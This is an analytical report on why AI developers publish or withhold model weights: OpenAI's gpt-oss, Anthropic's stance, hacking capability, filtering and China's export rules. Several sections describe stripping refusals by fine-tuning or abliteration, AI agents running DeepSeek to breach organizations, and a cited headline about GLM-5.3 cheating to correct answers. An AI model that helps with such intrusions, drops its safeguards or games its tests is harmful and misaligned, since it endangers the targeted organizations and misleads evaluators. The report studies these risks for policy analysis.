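Startups released the weights of their flagship models when another developer's free model had already made a closed one hard to sell, and withheld them when their own model was better than the free alternatives. Moonshot's and Mistral's businesses grew first, and in 2026 they responded by charging companies that host their models. The history of database companies would suggest that order.

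These cases are not fully independent. DeepSeek's success with R1 affected every Chinese developer at about the same time, so the open releases that followed may have had one cause. Mistral accounts for four of the seven rows. A company with a weak closed model is usually also unknown, poor and short of processors, and any of these could be the real reason it published its weights.

The recent run of releases doesn't prove much either. Moonshot, Z.ai, Mistral and Reflection all published the weights of their new flagship models in the second half of 2026. If each company had independently had a one-in-three chance of keeping its model closed, there would still have been about a one-in-five chance that all four would publish.

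The most informative case would be a startup with enough processors to serve its customers, a profitable API, and a model clearly better than any free one. None of these companies met all three conditions in 2026. Moonshot came closest on sales and quality, but it didn't have enough processors.

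## Whether closed laboratories will supply open models: OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had far more revenue than Moonshot or Z.ai, so regular releases from it would make the supply of open models less dependent on what startups can afford. But OpenAI chose models that it could give away while losing almost no business, and they did little to advance the capabilities of the best open models.

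### Two small models

Both are mixture-of-experts models that handle only text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger one has 116.8 billion parameters, with 5.1 billion active for each token, and the smaller one has 20.9 billion, with 3.6 billion active. OpenAI stored most of the weights at about four bits each instead of the usual 16, a technique called *quantization*. The larger model therefore fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. The licence is Apache 2.0, so anyone can host the models without paying OpenAI.

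OpenAI described the training only in outline. It trained the models on trillions of tokens of mostly English text, with an emphasis on science and code, and filtered out hazardous biological material. It then applied reinforcement learning methods similar to those it used for o3, its strongest reasoning model at the time. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours on Nvidia H100s. At $4 per processor-hour, the price assumed earlier for Reflection's Beam, the run would cost $8.4 million, excluding earlier research.

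Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote before the release that OpenAI had used only publicly known architectural components, so the weights would reveal no trade secrets. The model card describes how the model routes tokens to its experts, using a standard router that picks four of 128, and anyone with the weights can inspect the router. Goldman (2025) is therefore mistaken in saying, in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, that OpenAI didn't describe the routing. OpenAI did keep the training data and the details of its training methods secret.

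### How good they were

OpenAI's policy newsletter, OpenAI Global Affairs' *Open Weights and Open Gates* (2025), expressed the belief that these were "the best and most usable open models in the world". Goldman reports that OpenAI declined to test them against Chinese open models and left that to others. Artificial Analysis' *Analysis of OpenAI's gpt-oss models* (2025) made the comparison a day after the release:

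| Open model, August 2025 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (July version) | 235 billion | 22 billion | 64 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May version) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 59 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 48 |

On this index, gpt-oss did not surpass the best existing open model, even on the day it was released. It was, however, the best open model from the United States and the best model that people could run on a single H100.

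Artificial Analysis placed gpt-oss-120b above OpenAI's closed o3-mini and below o4-mini and o3. It came close to o4-mini in programming contests, with a rating of 2,622 against 2,719, according to The Decoder. It was worse at recalling facts. On a set of short factual questions, without web access, it gave wrong answers 78% of the time and right ones 17% of the time. (o4-mini did only slightly better, at 75% and 23%.)

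All these results are from 2025, and newer models have far surpassed them. On Artificial Analysis' revised index, gpt-oss-120b scored 12 and Claude Opus 5 scored 51 as of September 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Opus 5 vs gpt-oss-120b*). Small open models have also overtaken gpt-oss-120b. On an earlier version of the index, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper closed models (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Luna scores 38 on the revised index, more than three times gpt-oss-120b's score.

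### Why OpenAI published them

On 31 January 2025, days after DeepSeek's R1 unsettled the industry, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about releasing weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new open-source strategy wasn't the company's highest priority. Two months later he announced that an open model was coming.

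Outsiders most often mentioned competition as the motive. David Schubmehl, an analyst at the research firm IDC, told Tech Brew (2025) that the plan was a sign of pressure from DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral and Google. Naveen Rao of the data company Databricks put less weight on DeepSeek. He told Goldman (2025), in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*, that OpenAI would lose influence and goodwill if it ignored developers who work with open models. He also thought value was moving from models to the systems that companies build around them.

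OpenAI itself emphasized customers who can't or won't send their data to its servers. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that startups and developers wanted to adapt models, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. A bank may have to keep records in-house, and a factory machine may have no internet connection. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, pointed out that OpenAI couldn't meet all of such a customer's needs without its own local model. Google already had Gemma for this purpose.

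The last stated motive is American influence. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI describes AI models as a form of soft power and hopes that other countries will build on "US-led rails". It also cites the White House's AI Action Plan, which favoured open-weight models. The plan can't have caused the decision, because Altman announced the model in March and the plan only came out in July. But it gave OpenAI a chance to do something the government had just asked for.

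The models best fit the second of these explanations. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to beat DeepSeek, it would have published something larger than gpt-oss-120b, which trailed R1 by a point. It instead built models that fit on one processor or a laptop, which customers with private data need. DeepSeek may still explain why OpenAI released them in 2025, since those customers had existed for years.

OpenAI had previously argued against publishing its models because Chinese companies would use its technology to improve their own. That danger was small for gpt-oss because the best Chinese open models were already at least as good. The argument would be much stronger for a flagship model.

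### What the release cost OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, two days after gpt-oss. Customers who wanted the best model could buy GPT-5, and gpt-oss didn't compete with it. Those who only wanted a decent free model could already download R1 or Qwen3. The remaining market for gpt-oss was customers who were satisfied with the quality of o4-mini but didn't want to use a Chinese model.

Those buyers could save a lot by choosing gpt-oss-120b over o4-mini. Hosts charged a median of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.69 per million output tokens for gpt-oss-120b, while OpenAI charged $1.10 and $4.40 for o4-mini. A job with a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens would cost about $0.29 on gpt-oss-120b and $1.98 on o4-mini. OpenAI presumably lost some o4-mini customers this way, but it would have lost much of the income from o4-mini ($V$ in the terms used earlier) anyway, because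 it was about to replace that generation of models.

OpenAI also left users several reasons to pay for its products. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) directs developers who want images, built-in tools or easy integration to OpenAI's API. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users that spring, very few of whom would install a model themselves. Rao had predicted in April that OpenAI would publish something "big, but not too big", reasoning that it couldn't release a model that competed with its paid ones.

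OpenAI's closed models have since become so cheap that gpt-oss is even less of a threat to them. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna (max) vs. gpt-oss-120b (high)* puts the average price of a million tokens at about 17 cents for Luna and 18 cents for gpt-oss-120b. Luna uses more tokens, so a typical task still costs 18 cents on Luna and 11 cents on gpt-oss. Customers now have little reason to choose the open model unless they need to hold the weights themselves.

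### Testing the model as an attacker would

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's researchers trained a version of it to be as dangerous as they could make it. Most developers had tested only the version they planned to publish, and such tests give little information about what a determined attacker could turn it into. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

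OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its other abilities intact. They then trained one version on biological material, giving it access to a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles from security competitions. They compared both versions with o3, and the biology version with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as well.

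| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the harmful training | substantial gains, partly because the model stopped refusing | a slight gain, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | a point better on one in-house test, worse on the rest | worse on every test |
| Compared with open models | usually the best, often by a small margin | no comparison |

No model could complete any of five simulated attacks on a computer network without help. The models failed mostly because they managed their time badly, misused tools and abandoned promising approaches, rather than because they lacked hacking knowledge. Extra training on security puzzles didn't fix these problems.

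Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal rules for severe risks, a model has "High" biological capability if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, and its safety advisers concluded that the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss was too. OpenAI also judged that the release would add little to the biological capabilities already available in other open models.

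OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. It rejected a recommendation to measure how far the open model could supply the answers that closed models refuse to give. An attacker may need an open model only for those answers. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its test questions, most of which are harmless substitutes for dangerous ones. That is a fair reason to skip the measurement, but it also shows that the tests measure dangerous capabilities mostly indirectly.

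Reviewers also wanted OpenAI to use stronger supporting software throughout the tests, but it did so only in part. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so real attackers might get more out of the model. But they didn't give the Chinese models the same harmful training, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it probably was.

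A more basic problem with the comparison with other open models is that other companies' releases made gpt-oss look safer. SecureBio found the maliciously trained gpt-oss generally stronger than DeepSeek's R1, but new versions of Qwen and Kimi appeared during the testing, and OpenAI concluded that they had largely closed the gap. If every developer reasons this way, open models can become very dangerous through a series of steps that each look harmless. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and recommend judging a model's absolute risk as well.

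The test also does not support publishing a flagship model. In July 2025 OpenAI began treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so it could not have concluded that its best system fell below that level.

### Adoption

OpenAI made the models easy to get. At launch, Microsoft, Amazon and many smaller hosts offered them, and Microsoft prepared a version of the smaller model for Windows. Early partners included the French telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake. Hosts were still selling access to gpt-oss-120b in September 2026, when the input price was the same as a year earlier and the output price was slightly lower.

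OpenAI nonetheless remained far behind Alibaba in Lambert and Brand's download counts. Qwen and Meta together accounted for 80% of new derivatives in February 2026, so OpenAI's share was at most 20% and probably much smaller.

This is a modest result for a company as famous as OpenAI. The filtered training data, weak factual recall and lack of image input may have put some users off. Timing may matter more, because Alibaba published several new generations of small models after August 2025, and each gave developers a reason to come back.

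### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model. Its commercial reasons can easily be inferred from its business. It earns its money from its models and has no chip, advertising or cloud business that would gain from free models. Customers want Claude in particular, so $V$ is very large, and the company hardly needs the attention that a release brings.

Anthropic's safety policy also makes it unlikely to publish the weights of models it is trying to protect from theft. When it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it tightened security to make the weights harder to steal, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

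Neither reason applies strongly to a small, old model. Anthropic could copy OpenAI and release a model the size of gpt-oss-20b without losing many customers or adding much danger. But it may see little benefit, since it doesn't claim to champion openness and hasn't promised to release open models.

### Whether OpenAI will do it again

OpenAI appears not to have released a general-purpose open-weight model stronger than gpt-oss since August 2025. Between July and early November 2026, its release page listed GPT-5.6 and several GPT-6 models, all of them closed. In spring 2026, a user on its developer forum asked for a successor to gpt-oss in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. Neither source is proof, since the list is selective and the post is one person's request, but OpenAI would have good reason to publicize such a model.

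OpenAI did not promise a successor to gpt-oss. In its August 2025 announcement, it said only that it would listen to developers and might offer gpt-oss through its own API. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, had argued that spring for a balance between open and closed models, and OpenAI could claim that a single release achieved this. Rao thought the company was "talking out of both sides".

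A single release is a poor source of open capability because the weights don't improve. Epoch AI's index has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate a model falls about 18 points further behind the frontier in fifteen months.

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna, which left GPT-5.6 Luna in much the same position as o4-mini when gpt-oss came out. Releasing an open model as good as GPT-5.6 Luna would cost OpenAI little income, since Qwen 3.8 27B was already about as good and free, but it would bring little credit for the same reason. Wallace and colleagues had also expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, in which case OpenAI's own test would be an obstacle to releasing them. It isn't clear which of these considerations has mattered more.

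Closed laboratories are better seen as a backup source of open models. OpenAI published its open model about four months after announcing it, and the training run was cheap by the company's standards. It could presumably do so again if the government asked or if customers began to leave. But a closed laboratory has reason only to match the models others give away, not to exceed them. If Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot all stopped publishing open models, OpenAI could take the lead with a model well below its own best.

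## Whether dangerous capabilities will end full releases

Commercial reasons for withholding a model's weights affect companies one at a time, so when one company stops publishing, another can take its place. Concern about dangerous capabilities might affect every leading developer at once. Hacking is the capability most likely to raise that concern, because models that write software well are also getting better at finding and exploiting flaws in it.

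### What a developer can't take back

A company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up its ability to watch for misuse, ban users, improve its filters or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains. (AISI is Britain's AI Security Institute.)

The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but users can undo this training. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers did this to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 using *abliteration*, a way of altering a model so that it stops refusing. The altered model could still do most of its normal work. The American standards institute NIST (2026) found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open models, but noted that people who host it themselves can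 get around its safeguards.

Suppose a model has a probability $p$ of enabling serious attacks, which would do damage $H$ if nobody stopped them. A developer that controls the model notices after a share $k$ of the damage and cuts off access. Publishing the weights then adds an expected damage of

$$D = m\,p\,(1-k)\,H,$$

where $m$ is the share of the damage that attackers couldn't have done with models they already had. If $p$ is 5%, $k$ is 20%, $H$ is $10 billion and $m$ is 1, publishing adds $400 million. If a similar open model already exists and $m$ is only 0.1, it adds $40 million.

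The danger is therefore a stronger reason for caution for the first developer to publish a model at a new level of capability than for those that follow. Later developers can argue that their releases add little risk, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The harm also falls mostly on people outside the company, so a company that considers only its own income will ignore it unless laws, customers or its own staff force it to act.

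Developers weigh this danger against several benefits for defenders. Moonshot argues that open models help more organizations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, according to The Indian Express. Organizations can also run these models on confidential code and logs. But eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that whoever runs the model then has to do the monitoring.

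### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to keep most of these benefits while reducing the danger. Before it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the simulated tasks used for reinforcement learning, but kept general coding skills. It also trained a similar version without these cuts and compared the two on an in-house test, in which models find and exploit real software flaws in a controlled environment. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*:

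| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot reported all four figures, and nobody had independently verified them when they were published. If they are right, filtering doubled the share of tasks the model fails, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and the filtered model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

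Filtering may matter more for long attacks. If an attack needs five such successes in a row and failures are independent, the unfiltered version completes it 61% of the time, the released version 35% and K3 less than 1%. Retrying failed steps would narrow the difference between the two newer versions.

Filtering probably achieves so little because exploiting a flaw mostly takes skills that Moonshot wanted to keep, such as reading unfamiliar code, running programs and correcting mistakes. Z.ai had a similar experience. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during post-training. This evidence is weaker because Z.ai had deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI. However, Z.ai was surprised by how much better the model became at exploiting flaws.

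Still, filtering should last longer than refusal training. Suppressing a model's refusals restores access to the skills it already has, but teaching it a skill it never learned requires retraining. Moonshot's 81% applies to the model as published, so it doesn't show how much retraining could add.

Moonshot said it aimed not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin takes this to mean the frontier among freely available models. By that standard, the cuts to K3.1 Pro were just large enough, since it scores slightly below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash on Moonshot's test and would have scored above it without the cuts. But the frontier moves whenever another developer publishes a stronger model, so how much Moonshot holds back depends on what its competitors release.

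### Reviews, reductions and extra training

Z.ai instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for a safety review after launching the model on 14 August 2026. The weights came out around 28 August, based on NIST's account that people could download them two weeks after the launch. Ding and Anderson also give August. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) relays NIST's account, although its headline suggests late October.

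Z.ai used the model to search real code and says it found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium to high severity, according to ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026). It warned affected organizations before publishing the weights, but two weeks is a short time to fix so many flaws. The licence also requires some large hosting providers to pass a security review by Z.ai, which may prevent careless hosting but won't stop an attacker with a private copy.

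The review did little to make the published model refuse. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested the model on 13 simulated attacks. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

Tencent followed Moonshot's approach when it reduced Hy4's hacking abilities. Tencent's chief AI scientist expects dangerous biological skills to come next. If they do, the company may have to reduce those too.

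Meta relied on extra safety training for Muse Spark Open. If that training mainly taught the model to refuse, people with the weights can probably undo it.

All four companies eventually published their models. Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max, but commercial reasons explain that better than security concerns do. So far, dangerous capabilities have delayed and weakened open releases but have not ended them.

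### How far open models trail at hacking

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI used 70 short tasks that test particular skills, along with *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack. It then looked for the closed model that performed about as well as each open one.

| Open model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
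|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | cyber ranges | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI summarizes the open models' lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. This slightly understates the lag for DeepSeek's model, which did worse than that on the ranges. But AISI didn't tune its setup for the open models and thinks its results slightly underestimate them.

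Tests of later models have had mixed results. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and NIST's AI testing centre, tested K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so K3 would probably do worse against a well-protected company.

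GLM-5.3 was closer to the closed models on at least one test. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, Anthropic recorded complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts by GLM-5.3 and 56 of 410 by its own Claude Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if people fear open ones, but NIST separately placed GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models.

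Some of these skills may depend partly on memorized code. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on remembered copies of the code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so both sides of the comparison look better than they would on unfamiliar software.

### Attacks that used DeepSeek

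Attackers already use open-weight models. On 29 October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked spying group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), AI agents chose and sent the commands, mostly using DeepSeek, while a person picked the targets and stepped in at important decisions.

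CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organizations' systems. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) counts about 140 compromised targets, including cases where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence. The agents used familiar techniques, so the main change was that one operator could attack many more targets at once.

The campaign is better evidence that AI speeds up attacks than that open weights do. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the group's software, ARTEX, can apparently also use models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The group also used a second commercial model alongside DeepSeek. If the group ran its own copy of DeepSeek, nobody could have cut it off. But if it used DeepSeek through an API, the provider could have done so, and keeping the weights private wouldn't have prevented the attacks.

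Price also affects which models attackers use. The research firm TeamT5 says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is cheap and has weak safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. By August, TeamT5 had recorded no incident with Kimi K3, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a cyber range would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at listed prices. Withholding only the strongest open models would have left these attackers with the model they preferred, though today's expensive models may be cheap to run in a year or two.

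### When an open model might match GPT-6 Astra

At the start of September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, one level above High in its Preparedness Framework. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach that level. If open models trail by four to seven months, as AISI estimated, one would match Astra between early January and early April 2027. If the lag is six to ten months, as AISI measured for 2025, that would happen between March and July.

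The projection could fail for several reasons.

- AISI warned that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Mythos Preview was responsible for one of those jumps, and GLM-5.3 matched it on ExploitBench less than five months later. That is encouraging for the projection, but it is one test.
- The lag seems longer for whole attacks than for single skills. Irregular saw in GLM-5.3 a progression that it had first observed in a closed model released in December 2025, about eight months earlier.
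- Open developers may depend on distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain K3's weakness at hacking. Closed developers put safeguards on the public versions of their models, so competitors get few good examples of hacking to copy. A US official has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, but Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's progress to its own post-training.
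- Developers may filter more heavily as models improve, which would lengthen the lag in cybersecurity without changing it elsewhere.
- A company may build such a model and keep it closed, or a government may stop it from publishing the weights. The lag measures what open developers have done so far, when nobody had rated any model Critical.

An open model with matching average scores wouldn't necessarily be rated Critical either, because that rating depends on what a model can do to well-defended systems, and most of these tests don't include active defenders. The dates are mainly useful for estimating how soon the leading open developers may face the decision.

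### Closing, filtering or publishing

One policy is to publish models below a set level of danger and keep more dangerous ones closed. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Developers can't enforce this requirement once a model's weights are public, so keeping the weights private is the only dependable way to control who uses the model.

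But the open frontier depends on the least cautious capable developer. If Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta all stopped at the Critical level and DeepSeek didn't, attackers would wait only until DeepSeek caught up. The delay could still be valuable, because defenders can use closed models to find and fix flaws in the meantime. A lasting limit would need every capable developer to accept it, which probably takes governments. (China has proposed banning exports of some AI hacking tools.)

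Filtering requires less of developers, so it is more likely to spread. In Moonshot's own tests, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a coding test, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%, so removing the data doesn't seem to have made it much weaker as a product. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing such data is a good balance between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk.

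An independent laboratory could test how good a balance filtering strikes by training the filtered K3.1 Pro further on hacking and measuring the cost of reaching 90.5%. If the cost is a few thousand dollars, filtering will stop only casual users. If it is many millions, filtering would keep the full hacking skill from most criminals, though not from a government.

Others see open release as a defence. Zuckerberg, for example, argues that society is safest if everyone has strong AI. GLM-5.3's scores offer some support for this view, because a defender often needs only to find a flaw, while an attacker also has to exploit it. In Z.ai's tests, the model was level with Anthropic's Mythos 5 at finding flaws (84.5% against 83.8%) but well behind at exploiting them (54.4% against 78.0%).

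Once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. In one of the Vapor Panda attacks, the agents got in with keys that the victim had probably not changed since 2022. That victim needed to do routine maintenance, and a model that was better at finding flaws wouldn't have helped.

Tracking the flaws that Z.ai reported could show whether an open release helps attackers or defenders more. A short delay followed by publication would look reasonable if maintainers had fixed most of the serious flaws before attackers used them. If most were still unfixed months later, publishing the next such model would help attackers sooner than it helped defenders.

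## Whether governments will allow, forbid or pay for releases

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, so the Chinese government could reduce the strength of the best open models more than any single developer could. Webster has no doubt that the government could stop these companies from releasing weights, through the law or other means. In October 2026, China proposed export rules that would give officials a formal say over the largest models. The US government can't forbid Chinese companies from releasing weights, but it can make their models harder to train and sell.

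### What Beijing gains from open models

Free models help AI spread through China's own economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of more than 70% adoption for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. A factory that downloads a Qwen model can run it on its own computers, and neither the factory nor the government pays to train it.

Open models also give a country influence abroad. Webster points out that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's releases put Chinese technology into software around the world, and that people who build on it may come to see China more favourably or buy from its cloud companies. Cheap Chinese models could also force American laboratories to lower their high prices, which may appeal to Chinese officials who want to respond to American chip controls.

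Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 is weak evidence of any decision about open weights, although some observers took it as proof that China had committed itself to them. Xi called for openness and sharing, but he then said that AI must stay secure and controllable, and he closed by asking for better safeguards against losing control of it. Webster adds that Xi's phrase for openness comes from a 2017 plan, which officials wrote before large language models existed. Also in July 2026, Chinese authorities had been talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

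The companies had their own reasons to publish before Xi endorsed openness, and DeepSeek released R1 eighteen months before his speech. The endorsement doesn't oblige them to publish, as Alibaba showed by keeping Qwen4-Max closed four months after it.

Political favour is one part of $A$, the value of publishing, and probably a small part for a company with a lot of income. In the earlier example, publishing cost Moonshot $500 million a year by August 2026, and political favour would have to be very valuable to cover that. So far the state has contributed mainly by letting companies publish, though local governments do invest in developers. In March 2025 funds owned by Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan into Z.ai. But they got shares in return, and the sum was less than Z.ai spent on research in the first half of 2026.

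### The registration rule

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement No. 48. It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. China has kept this catalogue since 2001 and has used it for AI before, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

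The additions are only a draft, but a registration requirement took effect on the day of the announcement. Under it, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any technology on the proposed list, and exports already under way count too. A law firm's summary, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), lists what companies have to register:

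- transfers of a technology's ownership to a foreign entity,
- permission for a foreign entity to use technology held in China,
- changes that put such technology under foreign ownership or control,
- anything else the ministry later specifies.

According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, licensing a model's weights to a foreign customer is an example of the second item (*技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, 2026). The third would cover deals like Meta's purchase of Manus, a Chinese startup that had moved to Singapore. Chinese officials had to use an investment review to reverse that deal (ChinaTalk, 2026).

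How an open release fits is less obvious. Exporters have to report the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, according to 經濟通's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). A company that uploads weights to Hugging Face has no particular recipient and charges nothing. But the form has a space for exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk suspects is meant partly for open releases. Companies must judge for themselves whether they need to register, which probably encourages cautious ones to register everything.

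Registering differs from getting a licence. The ministry says it wants to know what companies are exporting and to prevent risks in the meantime. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue with a registration requirement, and thinks Beijing is collecting data to help it decide what to license.

On 22 October a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The process therefore took them six days at most. The rule only required the companies to register, although *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes this as a new approval. State media had a reason to reassure people, and it isn't clear which models were involved. Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November is better evidence that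 the requirement doesn't block strong models, because anyone could download the weights and check.

### Which models would need a licence

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that passes any one of these tests:

1. Its training took at least $10^{26}$ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic.
2. It has at least two trillion parameters.
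3. It ranks in the global top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture, and methods for training and running the model efficiently.

No Chinese model had passed the first test by 20 October. The largest training runs used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, a fifth of the threshold, according to Epoch AI data that ChinaTalk cites. Most Chinese flagships are mixture-of-experts models, which helps them stay below it. A common estimate of training computation is

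$$C = 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. A model with one trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, would reach $10^{26}$ only after about 330 trillion tokens, roughly nine times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. If all one trillion parameters were active, 17 trillion tokens would be enough.

The size test makes up for this, because it counts every parameter, active or not. In October it covered only Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen3.8. It will soon cover more models, since Z.ai is training one with about three trillion parameters and Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion. However, developers choose how many parameters a model has, so one could avoid the test by stopping at 1.9 trillion. Size is also an imperfect measure of strength. Z.ai says that its GLM-5.4, released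 in late November with 750 billion parameters, performs as well as models three or four times as large.

The ranking test leaves officials the most discretion. They could use Chinese or foreign rankings of overall performance, specialized skills, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency. ChinaTalk notes that a place in the top ten on one narrow measure might be enough to require a licence. Because only the rank at the time of export matters, a developer could also avoid the licence requirement by waiting. A model that ranks eighth in March may rank fourteenth in June. If developers did this, the models that raise the open frontier would be delayed longer.

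| Test | Kimi K3 | A new model with one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{26}$ operations | below | almost certainly below |
| Two trillion parameters | above, with 2.8 trillion | below |
| Global top ten | yes, third on Artificial Analysis's index in July | depends on the measure |
| Licence for the weights | no, because they are already public | only if it ranks in a top ten |

Kimi K3 shows how much depends on timing. It passes two of the tests, but Moonshot published its weights in July, and the draft excludes technology that is already public. Moonshot would still need a licence to give a foreign partner K3's unpublished training code. A similar model that came out after the final rules took effect would need a licence for its weights as well. (K3's own exclusion isn't completely certain. Its licence requires large hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot, and the ministry's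 statement doesn't settle whether a model with such terms counts as open source.)

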